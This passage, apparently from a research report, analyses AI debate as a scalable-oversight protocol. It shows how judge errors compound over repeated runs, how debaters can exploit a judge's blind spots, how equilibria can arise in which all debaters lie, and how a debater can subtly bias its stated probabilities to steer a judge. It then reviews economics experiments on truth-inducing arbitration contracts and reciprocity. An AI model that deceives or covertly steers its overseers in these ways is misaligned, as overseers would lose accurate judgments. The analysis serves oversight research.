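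The safety case sketch that Buhl and colleagues wrote for UK AISI requires evidence that systematic errors are small. A model that imitates human judges would decide the debates, so the sketch requires separate limits on how far human judgment strays from reality and how far the model strays from human judgment. Trial debates could supply some of the evidence. In mathematics, developers could compare people's verdicts with known answers, but the results might not carry over to fields without such answers. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is hard to know how low the error must be.

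### When one mistake decides the debate

A small error rate can cause serious problems in a protocol that repeats a debate many times. In the block-sensitivity protocol of Li and colleagues, a lie may go undetected in any one run, but it will almost certainly be detected over enough runs. Li and colleagues don't say how to combine the runs into one verdict, but their result implies that Alice loses the debate if she loses any run. With a perfect judge, this rule doesn't hurt an honest Alice because she wins every run.

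Li and colleagues do not consider a judge who errs, so this report calculates the following figures from their rules. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, a run exposes a lie with probability at least 1/64. Suppose there are 64 runs and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, independently in each run. An honest Alice then survives all 64 runs with probability 0.99^64, or about 53%, and loses about 47% of her debates.

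A lying Alice still does worse. Suppose each of her runs ends on a false claim with probability exactly 1/64, and the judge rejects 99% of false claims. She then loses a run with probability (1/64 × 0.99) + (63/64 × 0.01), or about 2.5%. About two fifths of that risk comes from the same false alarms that threaten an honest Alice, and more runs make both of them likelier to lose:

| Runs | Alice loses the debate if she loses | Honest Alice loses | Lying Alice loses |
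|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | that run | 1% | 2.5% |
| 64 | any run | 47% | 81% |
| 190 | any run | 85% | 99% |
| 900 | at least 15 runs | 4% | 97% |

The last row shows that a designer can repair the rule by counting losses, but this requires many more runs. Counting losses works because the example assumes random errors at a known rate.

Repetition and a higher threshold don't protect an honest Alice if Bob knows where the judge goes wrong. Bob is supposed to pick sub-claims at random with calculated probabilities, but the rules don't appear to stop him from choosing deliberately. If the tree ends in almost a million questions and the judge would wrongly reject only one in a thousand true answers, that still leaves nearly a thousand such mistakes, and Bob could steer Alice to one of them in every run. A designer could prevent this by having a machine draw the sub-claims with the same probabilities,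 but a dishonest Alice could still put her false claims where the judge tends to accept them.

Under a similar rule in UK AISI's sketch, developers use a research paper written by an AI system only if it comes out true in all n debates about it. If each debate had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound paper, 20 independent debates would reject 64% of sound papers. Here the false alarms mainly reduce usefulness. However, a paper with a flaw that judges reliably overlook would pass all 20 debates.

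### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for UK AISI, Irving (2025) tries to make debate safe against human errors when nobody knows which answers are wrong. The method assumes only that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. Bob may replace the human answers with his own on a set of questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors in up to a fraction ε of the answers.

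The literature survey from the block-sensitivity protocol illustrates this. Alice needs the support of at least 50 of 99 papers, and ε is 10%, so Bob may overrule the judge on nine. Suppose only 45 papers really support her, but the judge wrongly accepts seven more. She would win with 52, but Bob overrules the judge on those seven and she loses. He can also use this power to defeat a true claim. If 55 papers really support Alice, he can overrule the judge on nine of them and leave her with 46. If 66 support her, she still wins with 57. As with block sensitivity, this protection makes true claims with narrow support fail.

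The proposal depends on which set of questions is used to measure the fraction that people get wrong. UK AISI's post distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions that trained debaters bring to them. People might be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally receive, but about nearly all of those that debaters bring. Developers can observe which questions debaters bring, but they may not know the distribution of questions people normally receive. In both cases, the limit on errors remains an assumption.

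In practice, Bob also can't write out a verdict on every possible question in advance. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. Cliff starts from the same saved state each time, so its answer can't depend on how the debate is going. Checking Cliff on randomly drawn questions would show whether it overrules people too often. Cliff would still need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid that.

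In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he said, developers might raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", and it would base the choice of ε on competitiveness rather than safety.

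### Ignoring how debaters select evidence

Some systematic errors come from how the judge interprets evidence. In the model of Kovařík and Carey, the judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, but can take in only a limited number of facts. Each debater states only true facts and does best by giving an answer close to the judge's final belief. The judge errs by treating the facts as if nobody had selected them.

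The questions that Kovařík and Carey consider unfair include those where the answer is "yes" only if many facts are all true. Suppose a machine is safe only if it passes eight checks, it had a 50% chance of passing each one, and it passes all eight. The judge hears four facts from each side. The honest debater reports four passes, and the opponent reports only irrelevant facts. The judge estimates a 1 in 16 chance that the machine passed the other four checks, and concludes that it is probably unsafe. A judge who considered how the opponent chose which facts to report would realise that the opponent would have mentioned a failed check, so there probably isn't one.

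Kovařík and Carey describe two further kinds of difficult question. In an unstable debate, each new fact can reverse the judge's view, as when the question is whether an odd number of checks passed. Whoever speaks last then has a large advantage. A practical test for this is to swap the order of speakers. If their rewards change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Other questions allow distracting evidence. A dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem, and the honest one has to use a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. The dishonest debater can repeat this until the judge runs out of patience.

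They prove no theorem about how debate degrades as the judge gets worse, but they propose that future research measure how far, and in what ways, the scoring can depart from the ideal before a different debater wins. They also suggest studying a judge who starts with the wrong probabilities. Their formula for independent evidence illustrates the effect. Suppose the correct starting probability of "yes" is 50% and the debaters' combined evidence favours "yes" by 4 to 1. An unbiased judge ends at 80%. A judge who starts at 10% ends at about 31%, and both debaters would answer 31% because they do best by matching the judge's belief.

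Sornwanee studies the failure to allow for selection, which he calls selection neglect, in debates where the debaters argue for whole answers. Debaters can always find more evidence for any answer, so the judge should learn very little from the existence of another piece, but Sornwanee's judge updates on it anyway. Each possible answer has a score s, and the judge's probability for it is proportional to e^s. A piece of evidence for a false answer raises that answer's score by 1, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. A piece of evidence for the true answer raises its score by 1 + λ, where λ is positive if the truth is easier to support than a falsehood and negative if it is harder.

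His theorems concern questions with two possible answers. The debaters answer one after another, and each hears the earlier answers. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. If not, each debater presents one piece of evidence per round for many rounds, and the judge picks the answer with the higher score. One randomly chosen debater from the winning side gets a reward of 1. Each debater may also slightly prefer the judge to be right or to be wrong.

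If a debaters support the truth and b support the falsehood, each round adds a(1 + λ) to the score of the truth and b to the score of the falsehood. Sornwanee assumes that λ is small and that there are enough rounds to outweigh the judge's initial beliefs. The verdict then amounts to a head count of the debaters, with λ deciding only ties. He proves the two middle rows of the following table, and the same reasoning gives the other two:

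| The truth is | Debaters slightly prefer the judge to be | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| easier to support | right | All tell the truth | All tell the truth |
| easier to support | wrong | All tell the truth | All lie |
| harder to support | right | All lie | All tell the truth |
| harder to support | wrong | All lie | All lie |

When there are two debaters, Alice and Bob, and the truth is easier to support, a truth-teller beats a liar. If Bob tells the truth, Alice has a 1/2 chance of the reward if she agrees with him and no chance if she lies. If Bob lies, she is certain to get the reward if she tells the truth and has a 1/2 chance if she joins his lie. Telling the truth raises her chance by 1/2 in both cases, which outweighs any slight wish to see the judge go wrong. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, even with a judge who ignores selection.

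Adding a third debater changes this if all three slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. When the first two disagree, the third gets half the reward whichever side it joins, so it lies because of that slight preference. After hearing a true answer, the second debater can therefore expect half the reward by lying but only about a third by agreeing. The first debater foresees this and lies too. The judge hears three identical false answers and sees no evidence.

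Sornwanee's proof extends this reasoning to any number of debaters by working backwards from the last one, and it holds up when checked. For an even number n, the critical case arises when exactly n/2 debaters have already lied. One more lie would win, but at least n/2 + 1 debaters would then share the reward, whereas only n/2 share it if the next debater tells the truth. Telling the truth therefore raises that debater's expected reward by at least 4/(n(n + 2)), more than the limit of 1/n² that Sornwanee places on the debaters' preference about the judge. In the other cases, a debater who departs from the strategy loses and gets no reward. With an odd number there are no ties, so λ has no effect, and the last debater's choice depends on the preference when the others are evenly split.

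With four or more debaters, the result for even numbers depends on them answering in turn. If four debaters answer simultaneously, everyone lying is also an equilibrium, because a lone truth-teller would lose three to one.

The model leaves out refutation, since debaters can only add evidence for their own answers. With two debaters, the dominant strategy depends on whether λ is positive. If λ is negative, meaning the truth is harder to support than the falsehood, the same calculation makes lying dominant. Sornwanee notes that λ could vary from question to question because some truths have little evidence behind them. Two debaters would then be honest about some questions and lie about others, and repeating the debates would not correct this systematic error.

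### Winning honestly and steering the judge

A debater can also influence a judge whose verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and Alice can prove it in many ways. If she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, she can choose evidence that points to it. She wins with a true claim, and the judge also learns something about a question that was not under debate.

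Holland and colleagues analyse this possibility in the version of doubly-efficient debate where human answers vary. Bob and the judge have to tolerate small deviations in the probabilities Alice states for each step, because even an honest Alice can only estimate them from samples. If a hidden fact has two possible values, Alice can raise all her probabilities by a small amount Δ for one value and lower them by Δ for the other. No single figure looks wrong, but the outcomes the protocol draws from her figures are slightly biased in one direction.

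Let K be the limit on how sensitive the result is to small changes in the probabilities, and let d be 150K, rounded up. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the full computation gives "yes". Over T steps, the information the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it levels off. (Their discussion gives ΔT instead, which conflicts with their theorem.) Similarly, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, one toss reveals almost nothing about its bias, but tens of thousands make it clear. With K = 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. On these figures, the leak matters mainly for very long tasks.

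Alice wins about as often with or without the bias, so the rewards neither encourage nor discourage her from steering the judge, and even a slight interest in the hidden question could be enough to make her do it. The theorem covers only how much the debate record reveals about the hidden fact, so it doesn't show that the judge ends up misled. Holland and colleagues mention a version in which the debater pushes the judge towards a belief of its choice, but they prove nothing about it.

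Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average deviation over the last W steps, because averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant bias. With this check, Alice wins with probability at most 1/150 if her bias is 1/(d√W) or more, and an unbiased Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5. The 1/150 bound covers no bias below 1/(16d) unless W exceeds 256, and a larger W means more work for the judge. Alice might also escape the check by alternating the direction of her bias in a fixed pattern that keeps the average near zero. Holland and colleagues claim only that their remedy limits the constant bias they study.

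## Arbitration mechanisms that should make people truthful, and how people behaved in them

In the toy debate about the software library, Alice told the truth because she expected Bob to rebut a lie. Economists have designed contracts that rely on the same kind of threat, and have paid people to play the games these contracts create. A computer applies fixed rules in place of a human judge, so the experiments test whether the two parties to a dispute follow backward induction when their own money depends on it.

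### A value that no court can check

Suppose a seller makes a good for one particular buyer and can raise its value with extra effort. Both will know what the finished good is worth to the buyer, but a court can't find out. A contract that ties the price to the value therefore can't be enforced, because the buyer can claim that the good is worth very little. A seller who foresees this has no reason to make the effort, and both lose the benefit of a better good. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and they describe the good's value as observable but not verifiable.

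A court that doesn't know the facts can still check what the two parties said. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed that a game based on these statements and played in stages can make up for what the court doesn't know. In their simplest example, one party reports the facts, the other agrees or challenges, and after a challenge the first party has to choose between two options. The designer picks the options so that a truthful party prefers one and a liar prefers the other, so the choice reveals whether the party lied. Moore and Repullo conclude that if money or some other private good can change hands, games with at most three stages can enforce almost any rule that links outcomes to facts.

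### Report, challenge, counter-offer

For a buyer and a seller, the game goes as follows:

1. The buyer reports what the good is worth. If the seller lets the report stand, they trade at a price that depends on the reported value.
2. The seller may challenge the report instead. The buyer then pays a fine at once, whether or not the report was true.
3. After a challenge, the buyer receives a counter-offer, which is the chance to buy the good for slightly more than its reported value. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets this price and the buyer's fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller has to pay a fine too.

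Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, give the example of a good worth 200 that the buyer reports as worth 100. After a challenge, the buyer can buy it for 105. The other prices and the fines come from their experiment. Each fine is 250. Without a challenge, the price is 70 for a report of 100 and rises by 0.75 for each unit above that, so a report of 200 gives a price of 145. The table leaves out the seller's cost of effort, which is already spent.

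| Buyer reports | What follows | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (true) | No challenge | 55 | 145 |
| 200 | Challenge; buyer accepts at 205 | −255 | 455 |
| 200 | Challenge; buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |
| 100 (false) | No challenge | 130 | 70 |
| 100 | Challenge; buyer accepts at 105 | −155 | 355 |
| 100 | Challenge; buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |

The buyer makes the last decision. After a lie, accepting the counter-offer loses 155 and refusing it loses 250, so the buyer accepts. After a true report, the counter-offer costs more than the good is worth, so the buyer refuses. The seller, who moves just before, can foresee both responses. Challenging a lie brings the seller 355 instead of 70, while challenging a true report turns a gain of 145 into a loss of 250, so the seller challenges only lies. The buyer foresees this and tells the truth, which earns 55, because lying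 would lose 155. Exaggerating doesn't help either, since a report of 220 only raises the price to 160.

The same reasoning works for any price rule in which the price never falls as the value rises. Fehr and colleagues prove this in the online appendix to the final version of their study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), using conditions that a designer can always meet. Write p(r) for the ordinary price after a report r, c(r) for the counter-offer price and F for the buyer's fine. The counter-offer price must lie between the reported value and the next possible value, so that only a buyer who lied wants to accept the counter-offer. For every report, c(r) + F must exceed p(r), so that challenging a lie is profitable. The lowest counter-offer price plus F must also exceed the highest ordinary price, so that the buyer does better by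 telling the truth than by telling a lie that is challenged. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the buyer then tells the truth and is not challenged.

This result depends on ruling out a threat by the buyer to refuse any counter-offer. Suppose the buyer falsely reports 100 and the seller believes the threat. The seller then expects to lose 250 by challenging and so doesn't challenge, and the buyer never has to carry out the threat. These plans form a Nash equilibrium. Moore and Repullo describe an equilibrium of the same kind in their example and dismiss it because the threat isn't credible. A buyer who faced the counter-offer would give up 95 by refusing it, so subgame perfection assumes that the buyer would accept, and this off-path move keeps the buyer honest.

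### What buyers and sellers did when the fines were large

In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, the seller began each round by choosing low or high effort. Low effort cost the seller 30 and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer, while high effort cost 120 and produced one worth 260. The buyer saw the good's value and then reported a value from 100 to 300. Under the mechanism, high effort and a true report would earn each side 70. Without it, a buyer who cared only about money would always report 100 and pay 70, and a seller who had chosen high effort would lose 50. Participants played ten rounds with the mechanism, then ten in which either party could opt out of it.

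In the first phase of the main version of the experiment, 46 buyers each played ten rounds, for a total of 460. Sellers chose high effort in 57% of these rounds. According to the counts in the appendix, buyers told the truth in about 34% of rounds and told a small lie in 57%. A small lie meant reporting 100 for a good worth 120, or 200 to 240 for a good worth 260.

Sellers challenged only about a fifth of these small lies. When they did, both sides usually ended up paying 250 because the buyer refused the counter-offer. Buyers refused about 80% of counter-offers according to the working paper, and the 2021 appendix also calls refusal very probable. A buyer who had reported 240 instead of 260 could have bought the good for 245, so refusing cost 15. The same refusal cost the seller 745, the difference between receiving 495 and paying 250. Fehr and colleagues attribute the refusals to reciprocity,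 since a buyer who has just paid a large fine may see the challenge as hostile.

Most buyers therefore carried out the threat to reject the counter-offer, which is empty under subgame perfection. Of the sellers who faced a small lie, between 62% and 72%, depending on effort, thought that the buyer was unlikely to accept the counter-offer or would never accept it. Sellers who thought acceptance was likely were about 60 percentage points more likely to challenge than those who thought the buyer would never accept.

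Given these payoffs, it made sense for sellers not to challenge. A seller who let a report of 240 stand received 175. A challenge earned 495 if the buyer accepted and lost 250 if not, so it was worth making only if the chance of acceptance was above 57%. At the 20% chance that the working paper implies, a challenge lost about 100 on average, so the fine meant to deter unfounded challenges also deterred justified ones.

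The buyers' lies are harder to explain by money alone. About 82% of buyers thought sellers would never challenge a report of 240 or were unlikely to, and Fehr and colleagues call this belief correct. Yet the lie gained a buyer only 15 if it went unchallenged (85 instead of 70) and lost more than 300 if the seller challenged it. Sellers challenged reports of 240 after high effort 18% of the time. At that rate the lie earned about 25 on average, much less than the 70 for a true report that went unchallenged. Lying had the higher expected payoff only for a buyer who thought sellers almost never challenged small lies, or who expected them to challenge true reports nearly as often as small lies.

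In the second phase, buyers opted out of the mechanism in 58% of rounds. Opting out brought back the hold-up problem but removed the risk of paying 250.

### Rewarding honest buyers and lowering the fine

Fehr and colleagues then changed the payoffs without altering the predicted outcome. In the high-benefits treatment, with 52 participants, they lowered every ordinary price by 20 and kept the fines and counter-offers the same. A buyer gains from the lower price only if the seller doesn't challenge. Since true reports draw fewer challenges than lies, the change should raise the average return to honesty more than the average return to lying.

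Small lies became much rarer, falling to 16% of reports, and sellers challenged them more readily. Sellers also chose high effort more often, in 75% of rounds. But buyers still refused most counter-offers after a small lie. A pair's combined earnings averaged −7.9 over the first five rounds and 97.9 over the last five. Low effort and no mechanism would have given them 90, and 140 was possible.

The treatment also had a side effect that Fehr and colleagues hadn't expected. After high effort, buyers overstated the value in 38% of rounds and so paid more than they had to. They more likely did this out of fear than generosity, because after opting out of the mechanism they overstated the value in only 2 of 171 rounds. At the lower prices, an honest buyer earned 90 and the seller only 50, and buyers may have expected sellers to resent this and challenge even a true report. Only 39% of buyers were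 sure that sellers would never challenge a true report after high effort, compared with 66% in the main version. In fact, sellers challenged just 1 of the 90 true reports they received after high effort.

To test this explanation, Fehr and colleagues ran a version with 72 participants in which the seller could not challenge a true report. A real contract could not include this rule, because applying it requires knowing the value. Overstatement after high effort disappeared, and truth-telling rose significantly. Behavior in the later stages hardly changed. Sellers challenged 59% of small lies, as before, and buyers refused 87% of the resulting counter-offers. Fear of false challenges therefore explains the overstatement but not the refusals.

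The low-fine treatment, with 40 participants, cut both fines from 250 to 80 and kept the prices at their high-benefits levels. A smaller fine gives the buyer less reason to be angry and makes a refusal less damaging to the seller. The theory still predicts honesty, though the incentive to be honest is smaller.

| | Main version | High benefits | Low fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for each side | 250 | 250 | 80 |
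| Price for a report of 260 | 190 | 170 | 170 |
| High effort | 57% | 75% | 79% |
| True reports | 34% | 49% | 35% |
| Small lies | 57% | 16% | 14% |
| Small lies that sellers challenged | about 20% | 59% | 93% |
| Counter-offers refused after small lies | about 80% | 79% | 64% |
| Pairs that kept the mechanism | at most 42% | 34% | about 36% |

The lower fine made sellers much more willing to challenge. They challenged every small lie after high effort and most small lies after low effort. Buyers refused 64% of the counter-offers that followed, 15 percentage points lower than in the high-benefits treatment, but there were only 25 such challenges and the difference is not statistically significant.

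Many buyers who had seen high effort now reported 100 for a good worth 260, the largest lie available. They did so in 41% of these rounds, compared with 1% in the high-benefits treatment. They expected the challenge and nearly always accepted the counter-offer, so they paid 105 for the good plus the fine of 80, which left them a safe 75. A true report earned 90 if the seller let it stand and lost 80 if the seller challenged it, so lying was better for any buyer who thought the chance of a false challenge was above 9%. Sellers challenged 3 of the 46 true reports that followed high effort, or about 6.5%. At that rate, telling the truth earned 79 on average, only 4 more than lying, and was riskier.

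Attitudes to risk matter when the margin is this small. Fehr and colleagues also offered the participants a gamble with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. After high effort, buyers who rejected the gamble told the largest lie 64 times and the truth 34 times, while those who accepted it told the largest lie once and the truth 12 times. The incentive guarantee is based on average payoffs, so it does not cover a buyer who will accept a lower average payoff to avoid a gamble.

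None of these changes made people want the mechanism. In the high-benefits treatment, both parties kept it in 89 of 260 rounds. Sellers chose high effort in 79 of those rounds, but in only 17 of the 171 rounds in which someone had opted out. Sellers earned about 38 per round with the mechanism and 18 without it. Buyers earned less with it, about 71 compared with a little over 76, largely because they overstated the value. The party who opted out was nearly always the buyer. Fehr and colleagues later built a different design with reciprocity in mind, and it did better.

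### Honest behaviour at the end and lies at the beginning

Refusing a counter-offer cost the buyer little in these treatments. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) made refusal expensive to test whether the mechanism would work when reciprocity had little influence. In their game, the good is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, with equal probability. The buyer reports one of these values and pays half of it unless the seller challenges. Each fine is 25, and the counter-offer price is again the reported value plus 5.

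When the good is worth 70, an honest buyer earns 35. A buyer who reports 20 earns 60 if the seller does not challenge the report. If the seller does challenge it, the buyer can accept the counter-offer and earn 20, or refuse and lose 25. Refusing costs the buyer 45 and the seller 75, so the buyer pays 60 cents for each dollar the seller loses. In the main version of the earlier experiment, a buyer who had reported 240 paid about 2 cents for each dollar the seller lost.

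The main sessions took place at the University of Melbourne in 2009 with 348 undergraduates. Each student was either a buyer or a seller for all 20 rounds and met the same partner at most once in each half. The experimenters drew balls from a container to tell the players what the good was worth. In ten of the rounds, the container held either 20 red balls, which meant the good was worth 70, or 20 blue balls, which meant it was worth 20. Buyer and seller each saw one ball, drawn separately, so both knew the value for certain. The instructions listed the payoffs for every combination of choices, and the experimenters checked everyone's answers to practice questions before play began.

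The last two stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies but only 4.1% of true reports of 70. Buyers accepted more than 90% of counter-offers after a lie and refused every one that followed a true report. By the tenth round, none of these rates differed significantly from the prediction.

Even so, buyers lied in 30.8% of cases where the good was worth 70. The rate fell with experience, then levelled off at about a quarter in the last four rounds. Over the last five rounds, 61% of buyers never lied and 17% lied every time. Given how often sellers actually challenged, buyers earned about 32.5 on average from a true report and about 22.6 from a lie.

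People who behave this well in the later stages can evidently follow the reasoning. Aghion and colleagues conclude that many buyers instead mistrusted the sellers. Buyers who thought a true report was "likely" to be challenged were about 40 percentage points more likely to lie than those who thought it never would be. This gap might partly reflect differences between people. When Aghion and colleagues compared each buyer only with their own behavior in other rounds, it shrank to about 19 points.

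A follow-up with 90 participants measured beliefs more precisely by paying people for accurate estimates of the chance of a challenge. Buyers greatly overestimated how often sellers would challenge the truth and underestimated how often they would challenge a lie. The table shows how these errors affect average earnings for a buyer who responds to every challenge in the most profitable way.

| | Chance that the seller challenges the truth | Chance that the seller challenges a lie | Truth earns | Lie earns |
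|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sellers did | 9.1% | 85.0% | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| What buyers expected, on average | 30.4% | 58.7% | 16.8 | 36.5 |

Either mistake alone would have made lying look better than telling the truth. A buyer who feared false challenges as much as the average buyer did, but judged accurately what happens to lies, would expect to earn 16.8 from the truth and 26 from a lie. A buyer who judged false challenges accurately, but was as optimistic about lies as buyers usually were, would expect 29.5 from the truth and 36.5 from a lie.

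Even when buyers reported truthfully, their own estimates implied in 73% of cases that a lie would have earned them more. The figure was 79% when buyers lied. Aghion and colleagues infer that much of the honesty in the experiment came from a preference for being honest rather than from the mechanism's incentives. Counting only true reports would therefore overstate the mechanism's effect on honesty.

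Buyers continued to lie in the follow-up sessions, which lasted 30 or 40 rounds. Close to 40% of reports on the valuable good were still false in the last five rounds. About a quarter of buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds, and they told almost two thirds of all the lies. While they kept lying, these buyers could not find out how sellers respond to a true report. They could learn that sellers challenge nearly every lie, but that alone would not make honesty attractive, because a lie that is certain to be challenged still earns 20. This is more than the truth earns if the chance of a true report being challenged is above 25%, and the average buyer put that chance at 30%.

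Game theorists call this kind of pattern a self-confirming equilibrium. Everyone's beliefs fit what they see, and their mistaken beliefs are about moves they never make.

To test whether fear of false challenges caused the lies, Aghion and colleagues tried a simpler mechanism in which the seller could not challenge a report of 70. A contract could include this rule, since applying it requires knowing only what the buyer said. Lying fell dramatically. This is better evidence than the correlation because the experimenters removed the risk directly. It also suggests that the fear mattered more than optimism about lies. With the risk gone, the truth earned a certain 35, but at the average beliefs from the follow-up, a lie would still have seemed to earn 36.5, so optimism alone should have kept many buyers lying. The simpler rule works only because a buyer has no reason to overstate the value,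 so it would not be enough where both parties have to report truthfully.

### When the two parties are almost sure

In the other ten rounds of the main sessions, the experimenters replaced one or two of the 20 balls in each container with balls of the other colour, so the ball each player saw was misleading 5% or 10% of the time. The buyer and seller usually saw the same colour, but neither could be certain that they had.

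In theory, even a tiny amount of doubt destroys the truthful equilibrium. Suppose everyone reports and challenges honestly. A buyer sees a blue ball and reports 20, and the seller challenges. The buyer infers from the challenge that the seller saw a red ball. The two balls are equally reliable and conflict, so the good is equally likely to be worth 70 or 20, and its expected value is 45. The counter-offer price is only 25, so an honest buyer accepts, although the counter-offer was supposed to attract only liars. A seller who foresees this gains by challenging honest reports of 20 even after seeing a blue ball, so sellers no longer challenge only lies. The argument does not depend on how often the balls mislead, because two equally reliable signals that disagree always cancel out.

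As predicted, buyers who saw a red ball reported 20 more often when the information was less reliable. They did so in 30.8% of cases when it was perfect, 45.9% when it was 95% reliable, and 52.2% when it was 90% reliable. Experience did not reduce these rates. When the information was imperfect, sellers also made more false challenges, and buyers who had seen a blue ball and honestly reported 20 were more willing to accept the counter-offers that followed.

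The extra lies came more from buyers' expectations than from what sellers did. Buyers had become much more likely to believe that a lie would go unchallenged, and they had also grown more afraid that a true report would be challenged. But sellers who saw a red ball still challenged 85% to 89% of reports of 20, often enough that a buyer with accurate beliefs would have told the truth.

Aghion and colleagues also tested information that was right 99% of the time, and buyers lied about as often as they had at 95%. The simpler mechanism had worked very well when both players knew the value. With imperfect information, it still protected honest buyers from false challenges, but lies remained common.

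## Reciprocity: why people retaliate against a justified challenge

Fehr and colleagues attribute the refused counter-offers in their main experiment to reciprocity, and their model shows how strong that motive has to be. Other motives could also produce a refusal, though, and some of the results support reciprocity more strongly than others.

### Four reasons to turn down money

*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) models reciprocal people as reacting both to what they receive and to what they think the other person intended. Inequality-averse people care only about how the money is finally divided, and dislike having less than someone else and, usually to a lesser degree, having more. Spiteful people like to see others lose, regardless of what those others have done. People who make random errors want the money but choose the wrong option by accident.

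A buyer could refuse a counter-offer out of dislike of being behind, reciprocity, spite or carelessness. Suppose a buyer reported 240 for a good worth 260. Accepting leaves the buyer with −235 and the seller with 495, ignoring the cost of the seller's effort, while refusing leaves both with −250. Refusing therefore costs the buyer only 15, so a careless buyer loses little by it. It also closes a gap of 730, which matters to a buyer who hates being behind, and takes 745 from the seller, which matters to a reciprocal or spiteful buyer.

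Having a computer issue challenges at random could separate these motives. Reciprocal buyers would then have nobody to blame and should refuse less often, while spiteful and inequality-averse buyers should refuse as often as before. Fehr and colleagues did not run this test, and they acknowledge in their 2014 paper that models of inequality aversion can also produce some of the observed behaviour.

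### Putting a price on a grievance

Matthew Rabin introduced reciprocity into game theory in 1993, but his model ignores the order in which people move. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended it to games played in stages, where a player's view of the other can change after each move. In the version that Fehr and colleagues adapted for their first analysis, a player's utility is

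U = m + w × g × k

Here m is the player's own money, g is how kindly the player treats the other, k is how kindly the player thinks the other is treating them, and w is how much the player cares about reciprocity. A player with w = 0 cares only about money. Both g and k are positive for kind treatment and negative for unkind treatment. If the seller seems unkind, k is negative, and the buyer gains utility by being unkind in return, because g is then negative too and the product of two negative numbers is positive. If the seller seems kind, the buyer gains by being kind in return.

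Kindness has to be measured against some reference payoff. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger base theirs on what a player could have given the other by acting differently. In *Modelling Kindness* (2018), they defended this approach against Rabin's and repaired a flaw that Isoni and Sugden had found in it. Fehr and colleagues use a simpler reference, the payoff from honest play, which is 70 for each side in their main experiment. They also consider only retaliation, not rewards for kindness.

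Because of this choice of reference, the model predicts retaliation even against a justified challenge. A buyer who lied and then paid a fine of 250 ends up far below 70, and so counts as aggrieved, even though the lie provoked the challenge. The model assumes this grievance without explaining it. The size of the fine may be part of the reason, since reporting 240 instead of 260 takes only 15 from the seller, whereas the challenge immediately costs the buyer 250.

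The 2021 appendix rescales grievance to run from 0 to 1, and the buyer's grievance after a challenge is 1. Players maximise their own money minus ψ × grievance × the other player's money, so ψ is the most that a fully aggrieved player would pay to take one dollar from the other.

Let v be the good's value, c the counter-offer price and F the fine on each side. By refusing, the buyer gives up v − c. The seller loses the price c and the buyer's fine F, and also has to pay a fine of F. The buyer therefore refuses if

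ψ > (v − c) / (c + 2F)

After a report of 240, the counter-offer price is 245 and the threshold is 15/745, so a buyer refuses if they would pay slightly more than two cents to take a dollar from the seller. After a report of 100, the price is 105 and the threshold is 155/605, or about 26 cents. A weaker motive is enough for the buyer to refuse after the smaller lie, mainly because the counter-offer is then a worse deal for them. Refusing harms the seller only slightly more in that case.

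A designer can't solve this by making the counter-offer more generous. The counter-offer's price has to exceed the reported value, so after the smallest possible lie, refusing it costs the buyer at most the gap between one possible report and the next, which is 20 in this experiment. If buyers could report values in steps of 2, refusing after the smallest lie would cost less than 2, and a buyer willing to pay 0.3 cents per dollar to retaliate would refuse.

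Larger fines make the problem worse, because an angry buyer can then do more damage at the same cost of 15. After a report of 240, the threshold is 3.7 cents with fines of 80, but would be 0.7 cents with fines of 1,000.

### Why retaliation costs the seller more

A seller who sees a lie may be angry too, and might challenge it even when expecting the buyer to refuse the counter-offer. If the seller lets a report of 240 stand, the seller gets 175 and the buyer gets 85. If the seller challenges and the buyer refuses, both get −250. The seller would give up 425 to take 335 from the buyer, which requires a ψ above 425/335, or about 1.27. Fehr and colleagues note that experiments rarely find people willing to pay this much.

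The seller's threshold is over 60 times the buyer's because of when each side pays. The buyer pays the fine as soon as the seller challenges and can't recover it by accepting the counter-offer, so the fine doesn't affect the buyer's decision whether to refuse. The seller can still avoid a fine by not challenging, so the fine counts fully against retaliation.

Charging the buyer only after a refusal would remove this asymmetry, but it would also remove the buyer's incentive to report honestly. Refusing after a report of 240 would then cost the buyer 265 instead of 15. But a buyer who reported 100 could accept the counter-offer at 105 and gain 155, more than twice the 70 gained by reporting honestly.

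With both thresholds, the model predicts how the whole game will go when the good is worth 260 and each player knows the other's ψ:

- If the buyer's ψ is below 0.02, the buyer would accept a counter-offer after any lie. The seller would therefore challenge, and the buyer tells the truth.
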